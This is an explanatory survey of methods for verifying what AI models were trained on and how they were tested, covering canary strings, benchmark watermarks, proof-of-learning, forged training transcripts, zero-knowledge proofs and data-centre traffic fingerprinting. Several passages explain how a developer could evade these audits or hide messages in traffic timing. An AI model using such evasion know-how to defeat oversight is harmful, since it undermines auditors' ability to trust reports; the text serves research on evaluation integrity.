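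A fixed schedule makes omissions easier to notice. If a forecaster promises to publish one hash every Monday and reveal the forecast four weeks later, everyone can see a missed week. In a proposal for the logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, the company would publish a commitment to the current state of a private log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. After an incident, it could reveal the relevant entry with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. The proof would show that the entry was in the log at the time and that the company had only ever added to the log.

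Publishing at regular intervals also protects the company, because one hash per agent run would let competitors work out how many agents it used and when. But the company would still choose which entries to reveal, and it could leave an agent's actions out of the log. To catch this, an auditor would have to read the whole log and compare it with records the company does not control, such as a cloud provider's bills.

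### Failed runs and pre-registration

Selective disclosure is a bigger problem for claims about what a model can do, because runs are cheap and private. Carlini and colleagues report that one run of Mythos Preview, costing less than $50, found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A reader could not tell from a hash of the successful report whether the model had succeeded on its first attempt. Even a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per run has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand runs.

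Failed runs may not matter much for judging danger, because an attacker can also repeat runs and can tell at once which one succeeded if the target program crashes. Failed runs matter far more for comparing models, estimating costs, and tasks where somebody has to check every answer by hand. A company can also hide weaker results by testing several model variants privately and releasing only the best score.

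Medical researchers address a similar problem through pre-registration, which means publishing a trial's plan before collecting the data so that they cannot later pick whichever outcome looks best. A plan for testing an AI model would give the hash of the exact weights, the tasks, the prompts and tools, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the treatment of runs that crash. The developer would then report every run, because three successes could mean a success rate of 100% or 3%, depending on whether there were three runs or 100. If the tasks have to stay secret before the test, the developer can publish a hash of the plan first and the plan itself with the results.

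A developer could run a test, see a good result, and only then register a timestamped plan to match. A random beacon makes this harder. The developer registers a pool of 1,000 tasks and uses the next day's beacon value to choose 50 of them, so nobody can know beforehand which results will count. If the developer drops the test after a bad result, the plan stays in the registry without results, and readers can treat it as a failure. The developer could still have trained the model on all 1,000 tasks before registering.

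## Canary strings, from 2018

A test's creator can plant a string in it that exists nowhere else, and later check whether a model has learned that string. This can give evidence about whether the developer trained the model on the test, which a hash or a registered plan does not.

Canary strings began in privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model trained on private messages might reveal them to other users. They planted random sequences in training data and called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. In one experiment, they added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed "My social security number is 078-", the model supplied the remaining digits.

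### Exposure

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. A high probability does not show that the text was in the training data, because any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than a string of random words. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the planted canary with others they could have planted but did not. They rank all the candidates from most to least probable and calculate

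```
exposure = log2(number of candidates) - log2(rank of the planted one)
```

The main example in "The Secret Sharer" uses the canary "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, so there are 10^9 candidates. The researchers planted 281265017 in the training data, trained a model, and computed the probability it gave each candidate. The planted number ranked first, which gives an exposure of log2(10^9) − log2(1), or about 30. If it had ranked 1,000th, the exposure would have been about 20. A number that nobody planted would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. The second-ranked number, 281265117, differs from the canary by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

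The number of copies a model needs to memorise a canary varies greatly. A small translation model memorised one completely after four insertions. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, was trained on about a billion sequences. A canary inserted once left no measurable trace in the model, and 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only about 10. Two models with almost the same accuracy can also memorise very different amounts, depending on their training settings.

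### The BIG-bench string

In 2022 BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, used a canary for a different purpose. Every task file was meant to contain the same random identifier, so that developers could filter out any document containing it before training, as BIG-bench asked them to. This works only if developers cooperate. The string can also help detect whether a model was trained on these files, even without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can ask a finished model to recite it.

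According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the idea caught on, and many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string inside their own, so a developer filtering for that string would exclude those benchmarks without having heard of them. *Excess Separability* (2026), which recommends canaries to benchmark designers, states that the practice "has not spread". Neither gives a count. Some new benchmarks do include a canary. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, puts its own string in every item, which a filter for only the BIG-bench string would miss, and also publishes a hash commitment to its test items.

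*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another tester got it from Llama 3.1 405B on the third prompt, having given up on Meta's own chat site because the model there ran a web search. A string found by searching is not evidence about the model's training. The tester also asked GPT-4o mini, which made up a short string containing "C0FFEE". It is therefore important to turn off search and compare the answer with the real string.

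### Two ways to filter

In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (Blair, 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output the canary string, and concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Dave Orr, a researcher at Google, replied that the company chooses not to filter by canary string and instead searches its training data for the text of the benchmark questions, which also catches copies that have lost the string. Orr considers this the stronger method but would use both if it were up to him.

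On this account, the string's presence in Gemini's training data is unsurprising and is weak evidence about whether the questions were there too. In a follow-up post, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Blair argues that Google's method still lets through benchmarks it did not think to exclude, online discussions of a question's answer, and blog posts in which a model works through test problems. Orr replies that the search would catch the posts and discussions because they include the question, but this is true only if they quote it closely enough. The point about unknown benchmarks is harder to answer, because Google cannot search for questions it does not have, though it could search for a shared string in the files that contain them.

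Each method misses something that the other catches:

| Document | Search for the string | Search for the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a known test, marker removed | misses it | catches it |
| Marked file from a test the developer has never heard of | catches it | misses it |
| Marked post that discusses an answer without quoting the question | catches it | probably misses it |
| Reworded questions, no marker | misses it | often misses it |

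The last row may be the largest problem, because the standard filters removed few reworded equivalents when Spiesberger and colleagues tested them on Olmo 3's data. For the other rows, using both methods is clearly better, and little is lost because few documents containing the string are worth training on. Mowshowitz also favours using both in *Gemini 3 Pro is a Vast Intelligence with No Spine*, since a marked document may contain something relevant to a test without being a copy of it. Outsiders cannot check how well either method works because, as Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DyePack*, that would require access to the training data.

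Claude Opus 4.5 is a more puzzling case because, according to Blair, Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that the company filters out documents containing canary strings. If it does, at least one such document got past the filter, perhaps because a line break or a missing hyphen prevented an exact match, though that document may not have contained any test questions.

### Reciting the string, and failing to

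The BIG-bench identifier has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10^36 possible values, so no model could guess it. If a model recites the string without a search tool or a hint in the prompt, its training data must have included it. But the source could be a test file, a blog post that quotes the string, or text written by another model that had memorised it. Because so many benchmarks and posts share this string, its appearance does not identify any of them. Giving each file its own string would be best for detection, but it would make it harder to filter benchmarks out of training data.

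A model's failure to recite the string shows almost nothing about whether it trained on the questions. The developer may have removed the string and kept the questions, perhaps by accident, since programs that extract text from web pages often drop hidden text. The string may have appeared too few times for the model to learn it, or the developer may have trained the model not to recite such strings. The model may also have learned the string and then lost it. Carlini and colleagues measured exposure throughout training and found that it jumped each time the model processed the canary, then fell as training continued on other text.

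A model can rank a canary first among a billion candidates and still not produce it when prompted. In the nine-digit example, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small Llama model after 5,000 steps of further training on unrelated data. The researchers found the canary in the model's most probable output 37% of the time in one setting and never in another. Yet the model's loss on the canary's characters, which is higher when it assigns them lower probability, stayed within 1.6 times the baseline. A tester who only prompts for the string will therefore miss some models that have learned it.

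### Drawing the canary at random

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, describe a stronger design for convincing a judge that a model was trained on someone's data. The data owner lists m possible canaries, draws one at random, publishes the data with that canary in it, and keeps the others unpublished. Once the model is released, the owner ranks all m canaries by the probability the model gives them.

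If the published canary had no influence on the model, the model's ranking of the m candidates would be independent of the draw, just as if the owner had drawn the canary after training ended. The published canary would then have at most a k/m chance of ranking in the top k. With 1,000 candidates, for example, it would have at most a 0.3% chance of ranking in the top three.

This holds no matter how the developer trained the model. Tests that don't use a planted string have to estimate how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the data, which is much harder.

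A canary with exposure e ranks in the top 1/2^e of the candidates, so a canary that never influenced the model would have a 1/2^e chance of ranking that high. Ranking can therefore detect a canary that the model would never output. In Smart Compose, an exposure of 10 was far too low for anyone to extract the canary, but a canary that was never in the data would reach 10 less than once in a thousand tries.

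The guarantee requires a truly random draw and a canary that nobody else repeats. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition by imagining that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to the other names, because other people write about him. A better canary is a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code, where only the programs that collect web pages are likely to read it.

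A dishonest accuser could also publish a single string and, years later, compile a list of alternatives that the model happens to rank low. To rule this out, the owner can publish a hash commitment to the full list beforehand and use a random beacon to pick the canary. The owner should also report every model tested, because a test with a 1% false-positive rate will on average flag one of every 100 clean models.

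Some canaries are much easier to detect than others. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) attached a single token to the end of each of 1,000 ordinary passages and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on data that included them. By choosing tokens that were unlikely in that position, they detected 49.6% of the canaries at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.2% for an earlier method that used random tokens. The researchers suggest that developers who plant random tokens and find little memorisation may be underestimating how much their models retain.

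### Watermarking the questions

A developer can find and delete a canary string with one search. A watermark is harder to remove because the random choice affects the wording throughout the test.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, use a language model to reword each question before the test is released. At each step, they use a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and make the rewording model more likely to choose green tokens. In one example, an unfinished sentence about what determines an object's acceleration besides its mass becomes "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", with 73% green tokens. To test a suspect model, they feed it the reworded questions and count how often its next-token prediction is green. A model that never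 trained on them should average 50%.

Even a small difference can be conclusive. In one contaminated model, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. Chance would produce a result like that less than once in 10^38 tries.

Sander and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained models with a billion weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens, and varied how many times three tests appeared in the training data. Two of the tests, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, contain school science questions. The third was a set of 5,000 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The table shows how many percentage points each score rose, and the p-value, which is the probability that an uncontaminated model would make at least as many green predictions.

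| Times in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3, p = 0.001 | +3.1, p = 0.06 | +5.1, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5, p = 0.000003 | +9.9, p = 0.00003 | +10.2, p < 10^-12 |
| 16 | +18.2, p < 10^-12 | +24.9, p < 10^-12 | +23.5, p < 10^-12 |

The test works best when contamination has raised a model's score, because the copies that raise the score also leave the trace the test detects. It is weakest on ARC-Challenge, which has the least text. Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as a limit on the probability that the model is clean. That probability also depends on how common contamination is.

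Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, come closer to the random draw. They make several reworded versions of a test, each with its own key, publish one chosen at random and keep the rest private. They then check, question by question, whether the model gives the published wording a higher probability than the private ones. Comparing the published version with the human original would be unfair, because language models tend to give higher probabilities to text written by language models. They continued training a model with a billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens that included four tests, once each. Each test made up less than 0.001% of the data, but the method detected all four, with p-values from 0.0007 down to 0.0000066.

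Both methods need the model's predictions or probabilities, which companies often do not provide for models they host themselves. DyePack needs only the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues add questions containing odd phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!". For each phrase, they pick one answer option at random and mark it as correct, whether it is or not. A model trained on the file learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears. With ten options, the one a clean model chooses most often for a phrase has a 1/10 probability of matching the marked option. With eight phrases, the chance of seven or more matches is 8 × 0.1^7 × 0.9 + 0.1^8, or about 0.00007%. All five contaminated models tested matched on seven or eight phrases, up from at most one before contamination.

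This was a fairly easy case, because the last thing these models trained on was the test file itself. In DyePack's experiments, a tenth of the questions had planted answers. Organisers would have to leave those questions out of the real score without revealing which they were. A developer who noticed the phrases could delete those questions and train on the rest.

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) mark a test without using wrong answers. They draw 250 pairs of common words at random and have GPT-5 lightly edit the test so that the two words of a pair appear in the same question more often. Later they ask the suspect model to "generate a QA question" 20,000 times and count how often the two words of each pair appear together. A model that never trained on the test has no information about which pairs they drew, so the words in those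 pairs should appear together no more often than the words in other pairs. As with the random canary, this limits false positives without any assumption about the model.

They fine-tuned four small models on three watermarked tests, five times each, and compared their method with two others that also need only the model's output. They set the threshold at a p-value of 0.05, which about three of 60 clean models would fall below by chance.

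| Method | Runs detected, of 60 |
|---|---|
| Word pairs (Huang and colleagues) | 58 |
| TRACE, which also rewords questions with a watermark | 36 |
| Green tokens, counted in the model's output | 10 |

The word-pair method also worked when the test made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. STAMP detected a share thousands of times smaller, though with access to the model's probabilities. But STAMP's guarantee is weaker. Huang and colleagues ran it on uncontaminated models and found that its false-positive rate can exceed the stated level.

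A watermark test that finds nothing is more informative than a model's failure to recite a string. In the experiments by Sander and colleagues, every benchmark whose score rose about ten points from contamination had a watermark p-value of 0.00003 or less. Finding no watermark in a similar model would therefore be good evidence that copies of the published wording had not inflated its score by that much. It would not rule out training on reworded questions. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could weaken the watermark by rewording the questions, or avoid it by training only on the answers. The author also has to add the watermark before releasing the benchmark, so none of these methods can help with the many benchmarks already public without one.

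## Records and proofs of what a training run used, from 2021

Canaries and watermarks give evidence only about the data that contains them. A developer could support a much broader claim by keeping a training transcript, which records the data in order, the settings, the random seeds and the weights saved during the run. Anyone who trusted the transcript could search it for the disputed material. The difficulty is showing that the transcript is accurate and complete.

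### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed keeping a record of the training run, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief can copy the final weights, but only the people who trained the model have a log of how training produced them.

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to improve the predictions on that batch. Under proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records the settings, the examples in each batch and the hashes of those examples. To check this record, a verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow it and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

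Repeating a training step rarely reproduces the recorded weights exactly. Graphics chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different total. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats only some, such as those that changed the weights most.

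Both compromises weaken the scheme. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a forger can hide false steps within the accepted differences and exploit the rule for choosing which steps to repeat. They produced fake logs with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

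The scheme also assumes the wrong opponent for a non-exposure claim. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop a thief who has the final weights but no training log, and who wants to fake a log with less computation than the training took. A developer accused of training on a test has the genuine log and may need to change only a few entries.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) nevertheless suggested using proof-of-learning to check that a developer had used data from a public trust and no other dataset. Its example is a developer who trains first on a private collection of scraped data and then on the trust's data. It acknowledges that checking every step amounts to repeating the training, and that companies may not want to reveal their transcripts.

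### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set out to prove which data produced a model, even if the developer is willing to use any feasible amount of resources to cheat. They assume the developer trusts an auditor with the data, code and weights. Their protocol has seven steps.

1. The developer hashes every training document, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed:

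```
s = H( H(d_1), H(d_2), ..., H(d_a), r )
```

2. Two public random-number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer sets aside the last documents in that order and doesn't train on them.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints, which divide the run into segments.
4. The auditor receives the data, settings and checkpoints.
5. The auditor recalculates the seed, and checks that it gives the recorded starting weights and order and that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
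6. The auditor runs cheap tests on every segment.
7. The auditor re-runs the segments that look suspicious, along with some chosen at random.

The seed prevents a developer from starting with weights that had already learned from secret data, or arranging the documents so that training leads to weights chosen in advance. Changing one byte of one document changes the starting weights and the whole order of the documents. The developer can try different values of r, but each gives an unrelated result. The protocol doesn't require a timestamp, but publishing a timestamped s before training would also prove that the developer had settled on the list of documents by then.

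The cheap tests depend on a kind of short-term memory. Choi and colleagues found that a language model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it with the model's loss, which is lower when its predictions are better:

```
memorisation of d = average loss on the set-aside documents - loss on d
```

If a segment used the listed documents, the model's memorisation of them should jump between the checkpoints before and after it. The auditor samples 1% of these documents and counts how many had a jump larger than the median for the whole training set. If the listed order were false, about half would exceed the median. If 600 out of 1,000 did, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in a billion.

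A similar test limits how much of the listed data the developer could have skipped, since skipped documents should behave like the ones set aside. Suppose the auditor picks a threshold so that 10% of the set-aside documents have a jump below it, and finds that 2% of the segment's documents do too. Then at most a fifth of the segment can have been skipped, because 10% of any larger skipped share would be more than 2% of the segment.

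Neither test can find extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to try. This is a problem for non-exposure claims, which depend on there being no extra data. To find it, the auditor has to look for segments where the weights moved unusually far and re-run them.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false transcript.

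| False transcript | How the auditor can detect it |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier segments |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The usual memorisation of recent data is missing |
| One segment with 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more from GitHub | The weights move further than in nearby segments, and a re-run gives different weights |
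| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data skipped | The limit on missing data is higher than for an honest segment |

The lightweight tests used about 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting re-runs. Among the models tested, which had up to a billion weights, the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

The additions detected were large. One segment had about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million. A test with 200 questions of 200 tokens each has only 40,000 tokens. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* acknowledges that the method misses modest additions in a few segments and cannot yet detect copyright violations. A transcript that passes is therefore good evidence that no large dataset was hidden, but weak evidence that no single test leaked into the training data.

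The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data from those attempts doesn't exist yet when the developer has to calculate the seed. Ordinary fine-tuning is easier to include, since the developer can make a new seed for each new dataset. The auditor sees all the developer's secrets and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

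### Proving that a document is absent

A developer with a complete list of training documents may want to prove to an outsider that one document isn't on it, without showing the rest. A hash tree makes this possible if the hashes are in numerical order. Here is a list of eight, with each hash shortened to four digits:

```
position    1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8
hash      0412  1187  2960  3305  5521  6874  7740  9038
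```

Suppose the author of a test asks about a file whose hash is 4127. In an ordered list, it would come between 3305 and 5521. The developer reveals those two hashes, each with the three sibling hashes that connect it to the published root. Each proof also shows whether each sibling goes on the left or right, which establishes that the two hashes are in positions 4 and 5. These positions are adjacent, so 4127 isn't on the list. With 100 million documents, each of the two hashes would need 27 siblings, and the two proofs together would take up less than 2 kilobytes.

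The two neighbours reveal a little about the other data, because anyone can hash a document they suspect is there and compare. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe a version that avoids this. A secret key determines where each document goes in the tree, and the developer can prove that a position is correct without revealing the key. A random number hides the content of each leaf. With existing software, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

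These proofs take little compute, but each covers only one exact file. Adding a space to the end of the test file might change its hash from 4127 to 8350. The developer could then train on the altered copy and still prove, correctly, that 4127 is absent. The proof would also miss a paraphrase or another model's output.

An auditor with access to the data could search for near copies, but neither that search nor the proof can reveal a document that the developer used in training and left off the list. In the simple version, a developer could also put 4127 out of order at the end of the list and show the same two neighbours, though leaving it out would be easier. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that proofs about the list are meaningful only if the list matches the data used to train the model.

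### Forged transcripts

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a true transcript connecting the data to the weights can't prove that a model was trained without particular data, because different training data can produce the same weights. They were studying requests to remove a person's data from a model, where the owner has to prove that the model no longer depends on that data.

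Each training step uses only the average of the gradients in a batch. In a model with a single weight, three examples with gradients of 5, 1 and 0 have an average of 2, and so do three others with gradients of 3, 2 and 1. A developer who wants to hide an example can look for a different batch with almost the same average and record that batch in the transcript instead. The checkpoints don't change, and a verifier who repeats the step with the substituted batch gets nearly the recorded result.

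Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a full record of the weights during training cannot formally prove that a certain example was absent. They argue that a thief who stole only the finished model would struggle to fake such a record, but the developer who trained it already has the real one and only has to alter the parts that show the example was used. In their view, somebody has to audit the training process itself.

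In practice such forgeries are hard to make, because a real model has millions or billions of weights and the averages have to agree for all of them. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors from published forging methods with those from honestly repeating a step, using four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, honest repeats on the same type of chip differed by about one millionth at most. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger, so a verifier who had measured the honest error would easily notice.

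The gap was much smaller in the conditions that matter most for a leaked test. In bfloat16, a less precise number format used for training large models, replacing a whole batch gave errors about 100 times the honest level. When one example in a hundred needed replacing, the error was sometimes no larger than the honest level and sometimes ten times larger. Suliman and colleagues note that a forger has to succeed every time the example appears, and that forging is harder early in training. But large language models are often trained on most of their data about once, so a disputed document may appear in only one batch.

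Suliman and colleagues describe an argument by Baluta and others that a verifier should accept no error. Because computers are deterministic, the argument goes, a verifier with the same chips, software and random seeds should get exactly the same weights, and any difference points to cheating. Baluta and others also proved that existing forgery methods cannot forge a step exactly. Suliman and colleagues did get identical results on the same chip after turning off the automatic choice of the fastest calculation method. On a different chip, honest results differed by up to a millionth, so a verifier that accepts no error would reject an honest developer whose chip was different from its own. That difference is 100 times the usual error when repeating a step on one chip.

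Choi and colleagues add another defence by calculating the random seed from the training data. If a developer replaces a document after training, the seed changes and no longer matches the starting weights and data order. But a developer who plans ahead could calculate the seed from a clean list, then train on test questions in place of similar items on that list. Only re-running that segment of training could expose the substitution, and the difference might be too small to notice.

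*zkUnlearner* (2025) found that choosing batches with public randomness stops a forger from picking convenient ones, but doesn't stop the forger from replacing the disputed example with a near-twin that moves the weights in the same way. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), if the rest of the batch stays the same, the forger's success depends only on the replacement, however the batch was drawn.

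A perfect twin of a test question is another document that would have had exactly the same effect on the model. This is less worrying for a test score than it sounds, because the model would have scored the same if it had been trained on the twin instead. However, the most likely twin is a reworded copy of the question, and training on either one contaminates the model. In a dispute about copyright or credit, it still matters which of the two the developer used.

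### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show an auditor that a model's weights came from training on a committed dataset, without revealing the weights or the data. The developer's software turns the training calculation into a large set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold for the committed data, starting weights and final weights. Similar proofs can show that a committed model gave a particular answer. The developer could also prove that a filter had checked every training document for known test questions, although the proof would not make the filter miss fewer of them.

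The obstacle is how long the proofs take to compute. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reviewed existing systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) and found none that had proved any kind of training on a model with more than 13 billion weights. The system that reached that size, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Proving a million such steps one after another would take about eight years. For full training, their largest example is a system for image networks with tens of millions of weights, while the leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

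An earlier estimate puts the cost of proving a full training run at about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself, or about $50 trillion for a $100 million run. The existing systems also work with exact whole numbers, while graphics chips round as they go, so the systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of training steps. The developer would publish hashes of the dataset, starting weights and model design before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. Devices on the network would separately hash the messages passing between the machines, so the developer couldn't invent a consistent set of results for a run that never happened. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would repeat the calculation for each one and prove in zero knowledge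 that it matches the published hashes.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results. They say a working prototype would take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The repeatability figure comes from measurements of a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips, but the whole system doesn't exist yet, so the total is much less certain.

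Random sampling can also easily miss leaked test data that was used in only a few steps. If a developer used a leaked test in one step out of a million, an auditor who checked 1,000 steps would have a 0.1% chance of picking it. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models are mixture-of-experts models.

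### Secure hardware

Secure hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from a chip. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype built by the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip already present in most servers. As the machine starts, the chip records hashes of the machine's basic software, so any change to that software changes the hashes. The chip then signs a certificate that links the hashes of the training code, the data and the resulting weights.

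This adds little work to training, because the machine trains as usual and only has to hash and sign as well. But anyone relying on the certificate has to trust the chip's maker and believe that nobody has tampered with the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for international agreements, because only a handful of companies make suitable hardware. They expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years.

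AICert's certificates covered only fine-tuning, and as of 2024 no third party had audited AICert. A certificate is useful in a dispute about that stage, but it doesn't show what the model was trained on before fine-tuning. A developer could pretrain a model on a test without recording it, then get an accurate certificate showing that the fine-tuning didn't use the test.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

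All these methods start from what the developer says went into the training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, published at Oxford in April 2026) instead proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of a data centre. The aim is to help countries check each other's compliance with a future agreement on AI by making it hard to get the results of undeclared work out.

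A device would sit on every connection between the computers and the outside world, usually just after the point where incoming data is decrypted. It would hash the content of each message and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer kept the data. Later, the inspectors could pick a hash and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. If the developer couldn't produce data that matched, the inspectors would know something was missing.

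Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The hashes travel to the inspectors through an optical fibre with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends a copy of the light to the developer. The developer can check that only the correct hashes leave, but can't alter them. Both sides receive the hashes at almost the same time, so each can timestamp them independently.

Hashing alone wouldn't stop someone from hiding a message in the timing of the traffic or in the technical fields attached to each packet. The device would even out the timing and overwrite those fields. Some fields have to be unpredictable for security reasons, and whoever chose their values could use them to send secrets. To prevent this, each side would first publish a commitment to its own random number, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them.

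Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Storage might be the larger burden, because the developer has to keep all the recorded data for as long as anyone might ask about it. A chatbot that sends its answer one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes up about 200 kilobytes.

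Such a record could help with the hardest part of a non-exposure claim, data that the developer never listed, although the proposal isn't about contamination. In the invented timeline, developer B stated a training cutoff of 28 February, the test appeared on 10 March, and B published a hash of its model on 1 June. If inspectors had recorded all traffic into B's data centre from 28 February onwards, and B could open every hash to show that no new training data had arrived, that would be strong evidence for the stated cutoff.

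It would work only under strict conditions. Somebody would have to guard the building, since a person could carry the test in on a disk. B would have to show that the final model came from that data centre, which the proposal leaves to other methods. The site would also have to do nothing but training, because a data centre that serves customers takes in everything they type, which may include the test questions.

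## Statistical tests for a dataset in a finished model, from 2023

Most older benchmarks contain no canary or watermark, so outsiders usually have only the finished model to examine. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports on whether particular benchmarks had leaked into particular models or text collections. It separates searches of the training data from methods that use only the model's output, or the probabilities it assigns to text. These methods need no list of training documents, but they have to infer what training included from small differences in those probabilities.

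### The published order of a benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it gives to them in shuffled order. The order is arbitrary in most benchmarks, so a model that never trained on the file should give the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. Training on the file may teach the model which question follows which, and so raise the probability of the published order.

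The tester joins the questions into one long text and computes its probability under the model, then does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

```
p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)
```

Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the published order, so p = 3/100 = 0.03. As with a randomly drawn canary, an unexposed model would rank the published order in the top three of 100 only 3% of the time. With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, and a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

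Oren and colleagues therefore use a version that needs less computation. They cut the benchmark into blocks of consecutive questions and shuffle the questions within each block several times. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. If the model was not exposed to the benchmark, the differences should average zero. If five blocks gave differences of 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0, the average would be 2, and a one-sided t-test, which checks whether the average is above zero, would give a p-value of about 0.024. With more blocks, a small but consistent difference can produce an extremely low p-value.

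To measure how sensitive the statistical test is, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten test sets to the data, each with roughly 500 to 1,500 questions.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 2 × 10^-11, 3 × 10^-13, effectively 0 |
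| 50 or 100 | PIQA and three parts of MMLU | effectively 0 |

In a further experiment with one to seven copies, the threshold for detection was around four. Two copies were sometimes enough, but detection was not reliable with one.

They then tested four public models, LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of strong contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. This is weak evidence of contamination, because 31 tests on clean models would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

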